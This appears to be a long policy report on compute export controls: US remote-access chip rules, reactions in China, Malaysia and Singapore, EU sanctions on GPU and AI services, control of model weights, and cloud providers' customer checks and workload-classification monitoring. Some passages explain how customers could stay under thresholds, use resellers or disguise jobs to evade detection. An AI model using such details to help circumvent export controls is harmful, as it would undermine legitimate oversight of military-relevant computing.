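China's commerce ministry asked for talks and threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026), which drew on Bloomberg and Reuters accounts. The ministry also argued that the rule went against agreements between the two countries' leaders. The warning came days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Shenzhen, with a trade truce set to expire in January.

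Malaysia told its industry to comply. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that the government would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had explained the requirements. He particularly wanted to know how licensing would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021.

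By 1 December Johari had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced NVIDIA chips. He told parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce the rules without proper records of the customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). This is a serious practical weakness, because a host government that does not know who has the chips cannot easily tell when an owner has changed its tenants.

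On the same day the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar ones on investors from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as a response to the new rule. However, most of what he said concerned where companies may sell chips they make in Malaysia, rather than who may rent chips in a Malaysian data centre. His remarks leave it unclear how far his government would help to enforce section 744.24.

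Singapore offered more direct help. Its ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and American officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could help the US check how companies there used AI chips, and would act firmly against any that used the country to get around export controls (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).

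### Drone training jobs against the threshold

Most training jobs that matter to drones are far below 12 million. The chip counts come from each system's developers, except those for the two detector jobs, which are estimates.

| Job | Hardware | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift's racing policy | One RTX 3090 gaming card | About 2,300 | 0.02% |
| SkyDreamer, racing from camera images | Part of one A100 | Up to 4,992 | Up to 0.04% |
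| YOLO26s object detector | One H100 | 15,832 | 0.13% |
| OpenVLA, robot movements from instructions | 64 A100s | 319,000 | 2.7% |
| GAIA-1's central network, road scenes | 64 A100s | 319,000 | 2.7% |
| YOLO26x detector on five million frames | 64 H100s | 1.0 million | 8.4% |
| GR00T N1, humanoid robots | Up to 1,024 H100s | 16.2 million | 135% |
| Cosmos family, video for training robots | 10,000 H100s | 158 million | 1,320% |

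A provider could rent one H100 each to 757 Chinese drone developers at the same time and remain below the threshold, even if it had to count all the rentals together. The card used to train Swift isn't powerful enough to be a covered chip.

A customer who can wait also has less need to exceed the threshold. In a year, 757 H100s provide:

757 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 6.6 million chip-hours

The 50,000 chip-hours for GR00T N1 would take just under three days on those chips, and the final training run of the largest DINOv3 vision model would take about three and a half days. The whole DINOv3 project, including its experiments, would take 16 months, and the Cosmos family would take more than three years.

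These times are optimistic because they assume that the work divides evenly among the chips and that no chip breaks down. Doubling them would not change the result for the robot model or the final DINOv3 run.

Even a large language model can be trained within the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same TPP. On 757 such chips, that would take about five months. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments, and a competitive model in late 2026 may need much more computing. The threshold works mainly by slowing large projects, and a developer that falls five months behind may find its model out of date when it is finished.

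### The dispute over limits on computing power

Two publications from early 2026 argue that limits on computing power, such as this rule, miss much military AI. They are a February report on AI and uncrewed aircraft from RAND, an American research organisation, and the January paper *The LLM Mirage*.

BIS justifies its rule by arguing that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, or support cyber-espionage and disinformation. McFaul and Bresnick, who studied the Chinese military's procurement documents, also argue for restricting China's access to American computing. They say the military adopts models from China's leading laboratories, so anything that slows the laboratories also slows the military.

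The critics are right about the software that flies on a small drone, since the detector uses about a thousandth of the threshold and the racing policies use less. Lowering the threshold would not help much. A threshold of one million, a twelfth of the present level, would barely cover the 64-chip detector job and would still not cover OpenVLA. A threshold low enough to cover a single H100 would require licences for thousands of ordinary customers, and a developer could still train the same detector on a gaming card.

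Section 744.24 also does not cover the labelled images and onboard computers that these systems need. An American rule on Jetson modules or a Ukrainian decision about who may use the country's combat footage could affect the developer of a battlefield detector more than a change in the data-centre threshold would.

The argument for the rule is stronger when drones depend on large models, either to command a group of vehicles, as the Chinese military has tried to do with DeepSeek, or to help train the smaller models on board. In those cases, a delay at DeepSeek or Alibaba could eventually delay a military project.

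The size of that delay depends first on how much computing power the laboratories lose. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cited reports that foreign rentals might add about 60 per cent to China's supply of advanced AI computing. If so, losing all of them would reduce the total by:

60 / 160 = 37.5 per cent

This is a large cut, and a training run that used the whole supply would take 1.6 times as long. It is also an upper limit on the rule's effect, because BIS may approve some licences, recommender systems are exempt, and customers below the threshold can keep renting. The estimate of the rentals is also uncertain.

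The link from the laboratories to drones is weaker. Military units can keep using models they have already downloaded, so the rule can delay only the next model. That delay matters for drones only if the next model can do something useful that the current one cannot. It may well do so in writing software or planning complicated operations, but a better set of images would probably help more with recognising a vehicle in a camera image.

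McFaul and Bresnick's argument holds even without drones, because a slower laboratory could also produce weaker tools for hacking or intelligence analysis. The rule may be worth having for those reasons. But on the evidence available in late 2026, it would do little to stop a military from training the vision and navigation software for a small drone.

That judgement could change if drones begin to rely on general robot models like GR00T N1. Developers of such models would have more use for clusters above the threshold, especially if they had to train many versions or generate large amounts of simulated video. But a single training run for a model of GR00T N1's size would not need a cluster that large.

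## European rules on computing services and trained models

The European Union (EU) bans the rental of AI chips to Russian companies. It does this through sanctions, which can forbid a service even when no goods are shipped, whereas the American remote access rule works by controlling the chips that data centres receive. The EU ban covers only Russia, though similar restrictions apply to Belarus. A Chinese company that is not under sanctions can rent any number of chips in Frankfurt without breaking the ban.

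### The ban on computing services for Russia

The ban was part of the EU's nineteenth package of sanctions over the war in Ukraine. The Council of the EU's *Verordnung (EU) 2025/2033 des Rates* (2025), the German text of the package's main regulation, is dated 23 October 2025. The regulation amended Regulation 833/2014, whose Article 5n already barred EU companies from selling services such as auditing and IT consultancy to the Russian state and Russian companies.

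One of the new bans covers AI services, defined as "access to models or to platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference". Another covers quantum computing and high-performance computing, including computing on GPUs. Both have applied since 25 November 2025. A parallel regulation placed restrictions on AI-related services for Belarus, according to Interfax's *EU expands trade restrictions against Belarus* (2025).

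The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), guidance updated on 22 January 2026, gives examples of what the computing and AI bans cover. The computing ban covers renting out virtual machines or whole servers with GPUs, giving customers access to a cluster through a programming interface, and selling time on a supercomputer. The AI ban covers hosted models that produce text, images or code, and platforms where customers train or adapt their own models. Together, the two bans cover the infrastructure, platforms and hosted models that bills in the US Congress treat differently.

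Neither ban has a minimum size. A provider might argue that one chip is not "high-performance computing", since the Commission describes the aim as blocking access to large-scale computing power. That argument looks weak because the computing ban explicitly includes GPU computing, and the AI ban would also cover a platform for training a small detector. However, the Commission's guidance does not bind the courts.

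For rentals in an EU data centre, the European ban and the American rule of November 2026 lead to very different results:

| Customer | Chips rented | EU services ban | American remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian company | One H100 | Forbidden unless authorised | Below the threshold |
| Russian company | 1,000 H100s | Forbidden unless authorised | Licence needed for the chips |
| Chinese company | One H100 | Not covered | Below the threshold |
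| Chinese company | 1,000 H100s | Not covered | Licence needed for the chips |

A third ban in the same package prohibits EU companies from selling Russian organisations satellite images or the correction signals that make satellite positioning more precise. A drone that has lost its satellite signal could compare its camera view with maps made from such images. The ban does not cover pictures taken from drones or the GPS and Galileo signals that anyone can receive.

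### Customers and providers covered

The computing ban covers services to the Russian government and to companies or other organisations established in Russia. It does not cover private individuals there, so a Russian student may rent a chip for a personal project unless other sanctions prevent it. The ban also covers services provided indirectly, such as renting a chip to an engineer who is acting for a Russian employer.

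How the ban applies to corporate groups depends on the same word. A Moscow company's branch in Berlin counts as Russian because it has no separate legal existence, but a subsidiary incorporated in Germany does not, unless the service is really for the parent's benefit. The European Commission gives legal advice as an example. Help with leasing cars for local staff mostly benefits the subsidiary, while help with a new worldwide corporate structure probably benefits the parent too.

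A subsidiary could rent computing to train a detector for its own warehouse in Germany, or for drones that its parent company operates in Russia. The two jobs would look much the same to the provider. The difference may appear only after the rental has ended, because the subsidiary could send the trained model to Moscow months later.

Among suppliers, the ban applies to companies established in the EU, including those with Russian owners, and to EU citizens wherever they work. An EU provider that serves a Russian customer through a subsidiary in a third country may be supplying the service indirectly. The ban does not cover an independent Malaysian provider with no European staff or business, nor would the American rule on US persons.

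### Exceptions and enforcement

National authorities can authorise otherwise banned services on grounds that include humanitarian work, civil society projects that promote democracy, civil nuclear safety and exclusive use by a Russian company that is owned or partly controlled from the EU or a partner country. For example, a German-owned factory in Russia could apply to rent chips to train a detector for inspecting its roof. Authorities may also permit services that Russian nationals strictly need to contribute to international open-source projects.

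None of these grounds applies automatically to AI or computing services. Under the emergency exemption, for example, an EU company may provide satellite pictures needed for the response to a flood in Russia without prior authorisation, but it would need an authorisation on humanitarian grounds to rent a Russian organisation the chips to search those pictures for survivors.

Each application needs its own assessment, and an authorisation is valid only in the country that issued it. A provider with data centres in France and Finland may therefore need two. Governments must tell each other and the Commission about the authorisations they grant, but each country enforces the rules itself.

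A 2024 EU directive requires member states to treat intentional breaches of sanctions as crimes. They may exempt breaches involving services worth less than €10,000, but these remain unlawful and can still bring other penalties. Training YOLO26x from scratch, estimated earlier at $1,100, would fall far below that threshold. Regulation 833/2014 also protects a provider that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules.

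Breaches involving goods are easier to notice because they can show up in trade statistics. According to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), Kyrgyz imports of sensitive goods from the EU were almost 800 per cent higher in the first ten months of 2025 than before the war, and Kyrgyz exports of them to Russia were 1,200 per cent higher. In the regulation, part of the twentieth sanctions package, the Council responded by restricting two types of product, one of which includes drone telemetry equipment. Rented computing produces no such statistics, so finding a similar pattern would require the providers' records.

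### Sanctions packages since 2025

The twentieth package, of April 2026, added managed security services, such as outsourced monitoring for cyberattacks, to the banned list. The drone measures in the twenty-first, in July, mainly covered hardware. *EU Adopts 21st Russia Sanctions Package* (Albrecht vom Kolke, Benson and colleagues, 2026) lists new export restrictions on small motors for control surfaces, launch systems, ground equipment and devices that end a flight by remote command, and on software for using those devices. The package also restricted equipment for jamming or taking over drones. The law firm Covington's summary, *EU Adopts 21st Package of Russia Sanctions, Extends Belarus Sanctions* (2026), describes no change to the computing bans.

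The Commission proposed a twenty-second package on 23 November 2026. The measures described in Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026) concern banks, energy, shipping, travel and sport. The EU therefore seems to consider the 2025 wording on computing sufficient for now, but it keeps adding parts to the hardware lists in response to discoveries such as the Jetson modules in Russian drones.

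### The dual-use regulation and remote computing

For other countries, the main EU law is Regulation 2021/821, which controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. Under the regulation, exporting includes sending software or technology electronically outside the EU and making it available online to someone there. For example, a Dutch engineer who puts a controlled model on a server for a customer in Brazil is exporting it.

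The exporter of an electronic file is whoever decides to send it or make it available. That person does not have to be in the EU, unlike the exporter in BIS's 2009 opinion, who had to be in the United States. A customer in Brazil who trains a controlled model on servers in Amsterdam and downloads it therefore fits the definition. The customer should apply to the authorities where the file is located for a licence, but this would be difficult to enforce.

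Most small detectors are not on the control list, but Article 4 covers unlisted items intended for weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in military goods exported from the EU without permission. Suppose a French company plans to send an unlisted detector to Myanmar, which is under an EU arms embargo, and knows that the customer will build it into a military drone. The company must notify its national authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

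It is unclear whether the regulation's rule on military use applies to China. The regulation recognises arms embargoes imposed by formal decisions of the Council, the United Nations Security Council or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, but the EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration that its leaders made in 1989.

Article 8 controls technical assistance, which includes advice, training and other technical services, whether given in person or online. It also covers help to a foreign resident visiting the EU. The assistance must relate to a listed item and one of the uses in Article 4, unless a member state has extended the rule to unlisted items. A support engineer who helps to adapt a listed guidance program could need a licence, but a provider that only supplies a working machine probably does not.

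Remote use of a computer therefore seems to fall outside the regulation because the user never receives the computer, which is much the same reason as in the United States. The Commission's guidance on the Russian sanctions also supports a narrow reading of older service controls. It states that cloud services are generally not IT consultancy, although a separate ban covers certain business and industrial software even when customers use it through a cloud. The EU would have had little need for new wording in 2025 if the IT consultancy ban had already covered GPU rental.

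A member state could act alone, within limits. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that Article 9 lets national governments control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to restrict chipmaking machines. Because Article 9 covers items, it would suit a control on model files better than one on computing time.

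The EU's export regulation also has no equivalent of the American Entity List. To stop European providers from serving a particular Chinese university, the EU would have to use sanctions, which normally need the agreement of all 27 governments. They agreed to sanction Russia during a war in Europe, but would find it much harder to agree on sanctions involving a major trading partner.

### Access to public supercomputers

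Europe's largest public computers belong to a programme called EuroHPC, in which the EU and participating countries share the cost of supercomputers and the time on them. The biggest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 NVIDIA chips with the same processing performance as the H100:

24,000 × 15,832 ≈ 380 million

That is nearly 32 times the American threshold, so access to just over 3 per cent of the machine would exceed it.

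Eligibility depends mainly on where an applicant's institution is. According to *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, EuroHPC JU allocates supercomputer time to scientific, industrial and public-sector users, with a separate application track for each group. Users in countries associated with certain EU funding programmes can apply for its industrial AI scheme, which is free for small AI companies (EuroHPC JU presentation, 2025). The scheme ranges from a "playground" for beginners to large allocations chosen by a selection group.

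Applicants for the largest machines have to show that their program can use them well. The University of Stuttgart tells its researchers to expect a three-month evaluation and to supply a benchmark report, which shows how the program performs as it runs on more processors. They also need a detailed list of their algorithms. Reviewers learn a great deal about the calculation from these documents but little about who might use the result.

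The checks on individual users can be simple. According to IZUM's *EuroHPC Access*, applicants accepted to use Vega, a Slovenian supercomputer, return a data-protection form and the public half of a digital key, which staff add to the login system. The key lets the centre recognise the account later but does not show what the account holder intends.

Rules on military work differ between types of access. ENCCS (2021), a Swedish centre that supports supercomputer users, presented a policy under which companies could buy up to 20 per cent of the available computing, for civilian applications only. The policy excluded countries and persons under an EU embargo, and this paid access involved no peer review. *EuroHPC Projects*, from CINECA, the Italian centre that runs the Leonardo supercomputer, limits access to research and development, which could include military research. It also allows individual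 centres to set further restrictions.

A January 2026 amendment to the EuroHPC Regulation allows the EU to invest in much larger "AI gigafactories" and gives it a share of their computing time to pass on to European start-ups, according to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026). The amendment also excludes "high-risk vendors" from the supply chain, but this exclusion restricts who builds the machines, not what their users train.

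In April 2026 the Council of the EU barred universities, research institutes and companies doing research from accepting Russian funding, partly because Russian public money could give its beneficiaries access to European research infrastructure. The rule is easier to apply than a test of military purpose, because a grant has a named source.

### Open research on vision and robotics

A test of purpose works badly for vision and robotics research because researchers often do not know how their work will eventually be used. An interceptor drone must solve much the same problems as Delft's racing drone. The Delft team could truthfully give racing as its purpose, and a reader of the published paper could still apply the method to a weapon.

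Export law exempts "basic scientific research", which it defines narrowly as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. A theory of why neural networks generalise might qualify, but a project to make a drone recognise people in smoke probably would not, because it has an obvious practical aim.

A Dutch court applied that distinction in a dispute over bird flu research. The government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending an American journal a paper on how the virus could spread through the air between ferrets. He received the licence but challenged the requirement. In 2013 the court sided with the government, partly because it considered his work to have a practical aim. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left the wider question open.

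Few papers on object detection pose a comparable danger, and requiring a licence for all of them would overwhelm the authorities. Supercomputer centres can look more closely at a project that names a military partner, uses thermal images of weapons or refuses to publish. Checking for these signs would miss applicants who hide their purpose, and could also flag legitimate work on fire-fighting or work that involves industrial secrets.

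### When weights and training data are controlled

Once a model leaves the data centre, its legal treatment depends on what the file is for rather than on who used the computer. European governments take their technical lists largely from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its decisions are not binding in themselves, so members put them into their own laws. EU countries apply the dual-use list through Regulation 2021/821 and license military exports nationally.

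The group adds items to its list only by consensus, and Russia is a member. CSIS estimates that a new entry can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. A list that changes this slowly is unlikely to name particular AI models, so officials have to apply general categories to them.

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explained in a 2026 analysis that weights, algorithms and training data can count as software or as technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Software is controlled if a control list names it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for the controlled item to reach its listed performance or functions.

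In the control lists, "required" covers only the information that is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, not everything useful for achieving it. Every neural network detector depends on the method that adjusts weights to reduce errors, but that method does not give a military drone any particular controlled ability. The same is true of most general training programs.

Training data can come closer to meeting the test as developers prepare it. SIPRI notes that selecting and labelling data builds the developer's aims into the collection. Ten thousand thermal images with boxes around air-defence launchers have far fewer uses than a million unsorted aerial photographs, and may be what enables a weapon to recognise its target. Arms makers often commission their own data, which makes it easier to classify.

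Material in the public domain is generally exempt. In export law, material is in the public domain if people can pass it on without restriction, even if it is under copyright. Requiring a licence for a file that anyone can already download would achieve little and would burden thousands of civil users. A dataset whose owner must approve each new user is less clearly exempt. The exemption also may not cover a developer's initial publication of a controlled file, since putting it online makes it available abroad.

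### A general detector and one tuned for a weapon

A developer could train YOLO26s on the VisDrone dataset to find cars and pedestrians. An arms company could train the same model on its own thermal images so that an interceptor drone can recognise and pursue attack drones. Each trained version would be a 38-megabyte file.

| Test | General aerial detector | Detector for the interceptor |
|---|---|---|
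| Are the weights specially designed or modified for a controlled item? | Probably not, since they run on many drones and computers | Probably, since they are part of a weapon |
| Are the training data required technology? | No, ordinary street scenes give no controlled ability | Possibly, if recognition of the target depends on them |
| Is the material in the public domain? | Yes, if the developer publishes it without limits on sharing | No, if the company keeps it private |
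| Would an export from the EU need a licence? | Usually only for a prohibited use or user | Probably, as military software |

Unlike the withdrawn American control on model weights, the European tests do not depend on how much computing was used to train a model, so they can cover a small weights file that matters to a weapon.

Some civil drones are an intermediate case because they are on the dual-use list, including some that can fly for an hour or more beyond the operator's sight. If a company adapts the general detector to help steer one of these drones, the new version may count as software specially designed for a listed item, even if the drone inspects pipelines. SIPRI warns that governments differ in how strictly they apply the phrase, so two EU countries could reach different decisions about the same file.

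The reverse problem is more serious for arms control. A military could install the general detector on a weapon without changing the model's weights. The file would not have been specially designed for that purpose, and if it was public, the military could have obtained it without anyone exporting it. Article 4 could cover a private sale to an embargoed country, but only if the seller knew of the military use or an authority had warned the seller about it.

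Authorities also struggle to detect these exports. A model file may list "launcher" among the object classes, but a developer can replace the class names with numbers without affecting the detector. The training images, order documents and correspondence are better evidence of purpose, and they stay with the developer. SIPRI therefore points to audits with digital forensics as a way to find violations.

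Brockmann also proposes clearer national guidance on the two tests, and list entries for particularly sensitive systems such as facial recognition. An entry for target recognition would be harder to write. If it specified a level of performance, such as finding vehicles from the air with a given accuracy, it would also cover traffic counters. An entry that described military targets would cover the interceptor's detector, but most of the detector's abilities would still come from the public model the company started with.

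## Customer checks and workload monitoring by cloud providers

Rules on remote access tend to rely on cloud providers because they deal with the customers and run the machines. The H200 licences of January 2026 require a list of certain remote users. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres are expected to investigate who owns their customers. The effectiveness of such rules is limited by how well providers can find out who their customers are and what they are doing.

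### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. The records they describe range from easily falsified to very hard to alter:

| Information | Examples | How useful it is |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, login times, device, language | Providers already hold it, but customers can falsify much of it |
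| Billing for machines | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Customers can hardly alter it |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines, data sent in and out | Customers can change the patterns, usually at a cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Only some providers collect it, and customers can change the patterns |
| Content | Code, images, labels, training settings | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

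A cloud provider can use a customer's bill to work out the most computing the customer could have done. Eight H100s rented for a day supply 192 chip-hours. That is far too little to train a language model like DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, but it would be enough to train the small object detector YOLO26s from scratch 18 times, on images of any subject.

Contracts usually allow a provider's staff to open customer data only with the customer's permission, to keep the service working, or when the law requires it. Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but not while an ordinary program is training on them. Newer chips such as the H100 can also protect data during training by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the data centre's operator cannot access.

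The same hardware could help with oversight because it can produce a signed statement that a customer used a certain dataset or ran a certain safety test. The customer can share that statement without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated these methods in commercial use.

Even if a cloud provider could open every file a customer stored, it could not always tell what the files were for. For example, a folder of aerial photographs with boxes drawn around lorries could belong to a road authority or an army.

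### Checking a customer step by step

Suppose a survey company in Brazil asks to rent 64 H100s. The provider first confirms that the company exists and that the person opening the account works for it. It collects a name, address, telephone number and means of payment, then compares them with a company register or an identity document, because a working bank card proves only that someone can pay.

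The provider then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Under a common test, which BIS adopted in its 2024 proposal, a beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of the company or exercises "substantial control" over it. Three people holding 40, 35 and 25 per cent would all qualify, but if five people held 20 per cent each, only those who exercised substantial control would.

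Next, the provider asks what the chips are for and can check whether the answer fits the size of the order. Sixty-four chips for two days would suit training a large detector on five million frames, but 1,000 chips for three months would be far more than that job needs. This check can expose an implausible answer, but not a false answer that fits the order.

Screening software then compares the names of the company and its owners with the Entity List and with American, European and other sanctions lists. Chinese, Russian and Arabic names can have several spellings in Latin letters, so the software also looks for near matches, and an employee decides which are real. If a name is on a sanctions list, the provider may be forbidden to serve the customer, but the Entity List alone does not normally restrict a rental. A newly founded company will probably not be on any of these lists.

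A customer's answers go out of date, so a provider has good reason to repeat the checks if the company gets a new owner, adds users or asks for ten times as many chips. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest using "enhanced due diligence", a banking practice that can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

### The identification rule proposed in 2024

American law does not generally require cloud providers to take all these steps. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which BIS published on 29 January 2024, proposed making some of them compulsory. The proposal grew out of Executive Order 13984, signed in January 2021, and targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers and move to new ones before investigators can trace them.

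Each American provider would have had to write a customer identification programme, collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, e-mail address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The provider would have had to keep the records for two years after someone last used or closed the account. Each year it would have had to update the programme and tell the Commerce Department how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

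BIS set no minimum size, so even free trial accounts were included. But it left out national identity numbers, which it considered too burdensome to verify. Its minimum list of data also omitted the purpose of the rental, so a provider could have complied fully without asking the survey company what it wanted to train.

A separate part of the proposal would have required providers to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. The definition of such a model was based mainly on a category of general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights. Even YOLO26x has only 55.7 million weights, so the reports would rarely have covered the training of drone detectors.

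The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and there was no public sign of a final rule by early December 2026. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not finalised. The duty to report large models was based on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The identity checks have a firmer legal basis, because the national emergency underlying the 2021 order continues, according to a March notice in the Federal Register (2026). BIS could therefore still finalise the checks.

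### Owners and the suspended affiliates rule

A listed organisation may own a customer that is not itself on any list. In September 2025 BIS tried to address this with its affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. International Trade Insights (2025) explains that BIS modelled the rule on the Treasury Department's approach to sanctions, which adds together the direct and indirect holdings of all listed owners.

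If a listed university owns 30 per cent of a drone company and a listed institute owns 25 per cent, the rule would cover the company because together they hold 55 per cent. To work this out, a supplier has to find both shareholders, recognise both as listed and know the size of each stake. If either shareholder owns its stake through a holding company in another country, the supplier also needs that country's records, which may be secret or years old. A small sale of shares can later take the total below half without the supplier hearing about it.

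BIS anticipated that some suppliers would know of a listed owner but be unable to determine its percentage stake. Those suppliers would have had to obtain a licence. This put the burden of missing information on the supplier, but it did not address owners the supplier had never discovered.

BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, less than six weeks after publishing it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Until then, a company majority-owned by a party on the Entity List does not automatically fall under the List's restrictions, so BIS has to name each subsidiary it wants to restrict, as it did with four Megaspeed subsidiaries. Thomson Reuters notes that suppliers must still screen customers and follow up warning signs.

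The affiliates rule covers exports of items, so even in force it would not have stopped such a company from renting a few chips. It matters more to a data centre that wants to buy them. A provider that wanted to follow all the American tests would have to check each customer's ownership for individuals with 25 per cent (the identification proposal), listed organisations with a combined 50 per cent (the affiliates rule), and the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters (the remote access rule).

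### What resellers do to the chain of knowledge

Many customers buy computing time from a reseller and never deal with the company that owns the chips. The reseller holds an account with a large provider and often offers local-language support and invoices in local currency. Shenzhen University, for example, obtained its AWS servers through Yunda Technology.

When a customer goes through a reseller, the large provider can see how many chips are running and how heavily they are used, but the account is in the reseller's name. The reseller knows who is paying but may have little information about the machines. If it sells to a second reseller, it may not know the final customer either. Internet addresses sometimes reveal where the users are, but they can be misleading.

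This also affects legal responsibility, because many export rules depend on the provider having certain knowledge, and each extra firm in the chain makes that less likely.

BIS's 2024 proposal would have let American providers work only with foreign resellers that ran identification programmes of the same standard. A provider would have had 10 days to hand over a reseller's written programme on request, and 30 days to end the relationship once it had evidence that the reseller was not carrying out the programme. The proposal did not count foreign subsidiaries of American providers as providers. BIS could not say how many foreign resellers there were, because the providers treat that as a business secret.

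### Inferring the type of work

Customers may lie about their work, but a provider can try to infer it from how they use its machines. Heim and colleagues call this workload classification. They wanted to tell whether a customer was training a very large model, without reading the customer's code or data.

A provider would start with simple thresholds, such as the number of linked chips. It would then run known jobs on its own hardware, record measurements such as power draw and network traffic, and train a classifier to recognise the patterns. When a customer rents a large cluster, the provider would have them declare its intended use and ask questions if the declaration disagreed with the classifier's result.

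The method is possible because training, unlike inference, repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update. This cycle produces a regular pattern in a chip's power use, and the chips in a cluster exchange data at regular points in it.

Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs on a research cluster. They doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5 per cent might also be far too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

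### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Single measurements have proved unreliable for telling AI training from other workloads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large language models with 8-bit numbers, so low numerical precision does not rule out training. Power use is also ambiguous, because a climate simulation can keep a cluster as busy as AI training does. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found no published study that measured false alarms when power was the only evidence.

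Combining several measurements works better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including temperature, power, memory use and traffic to the rest of the computer. They took each reading once a second, which does not noticeably slow the customer's job. Their data covered nine chip models and 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as rendering and physics simulation.

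The classifier correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of undisguised jobs. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other jobs. Five seconds of readings gave almost the same accuracy as 30. Accuracy was lower on unfamiliar hardware. A classifier trained on one data-centre chip was usually more than 90 per cent accurate on another, but one trained on gaming cards often fell below 50 per cent on data-centre chips. Accuracy also dropped to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised jobs.

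A cloud provider can generally trust readings from the machines it controls, but an outside inspector may not, since an operator could falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore used an external probe to measure the current flowing into an H200 chip ten million times a second. They distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, using 930 five-second recordings that covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Weight updates were particularly easy to recognise. The test involved one chip, whereas a working data centre has thousands running different jobs on the same power supply.

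Later work has begun to address that difference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a facility whose meter shows the total power of several jobs at once, and tries to detect undeclared training within that total. The model uses power values from a single accelerator board, so it is still some way from a test on a full-size site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares a chip's current with the work its operator has declared. This is closer to what a provider would want to check, which is whether the customer is doing what it said.

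All these methods distinguish types of computation, so even a perfect classifier could not tell whether a customer was training a model to detect deer or tanks.

### One million small jobs

Even an accurate classifier is hard to use when the jobs it looks for are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider runs one million small training jobs a year and ten of them are for weapons. A hypothetical classifier that labels both harmless and harmful jobs correctly 99 per cent of the time would flag about 10,000 harmless jobs along with about ten weapons jobs.

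False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Correct alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

Share of alarms that are correct: 10 / 10,010 ≈ 0.1 per cent

The provider would catch nearly all the harmful jobs, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. If staff spent an hour on each alarm, the work would keep about five people busy for a year. Because they would see about a thousand false alarms for each real case, they would also be likely to dismiss a real one. For half the alarms to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only one harmless job in 100,000.

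Other evidence can narrow the search. If customer checks picked out 10,000 suspicious jobs, running the same classifier on only those jobs would raise about 100 false alarms. However, this would miss any harmful job from a customer who had passed the checks.

Very large jobs are easier to single out because they are rare. A provider might have 200 customers with more than 758 H100s each, the American threshold. At the same error rate, it would get two false alarms, and it could resolve both by calling people it already knows from negotiating the contracts. Large training runs also leave clearer traces. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the number of chips, their steady use near full capacity and the distinctive traffic between them.

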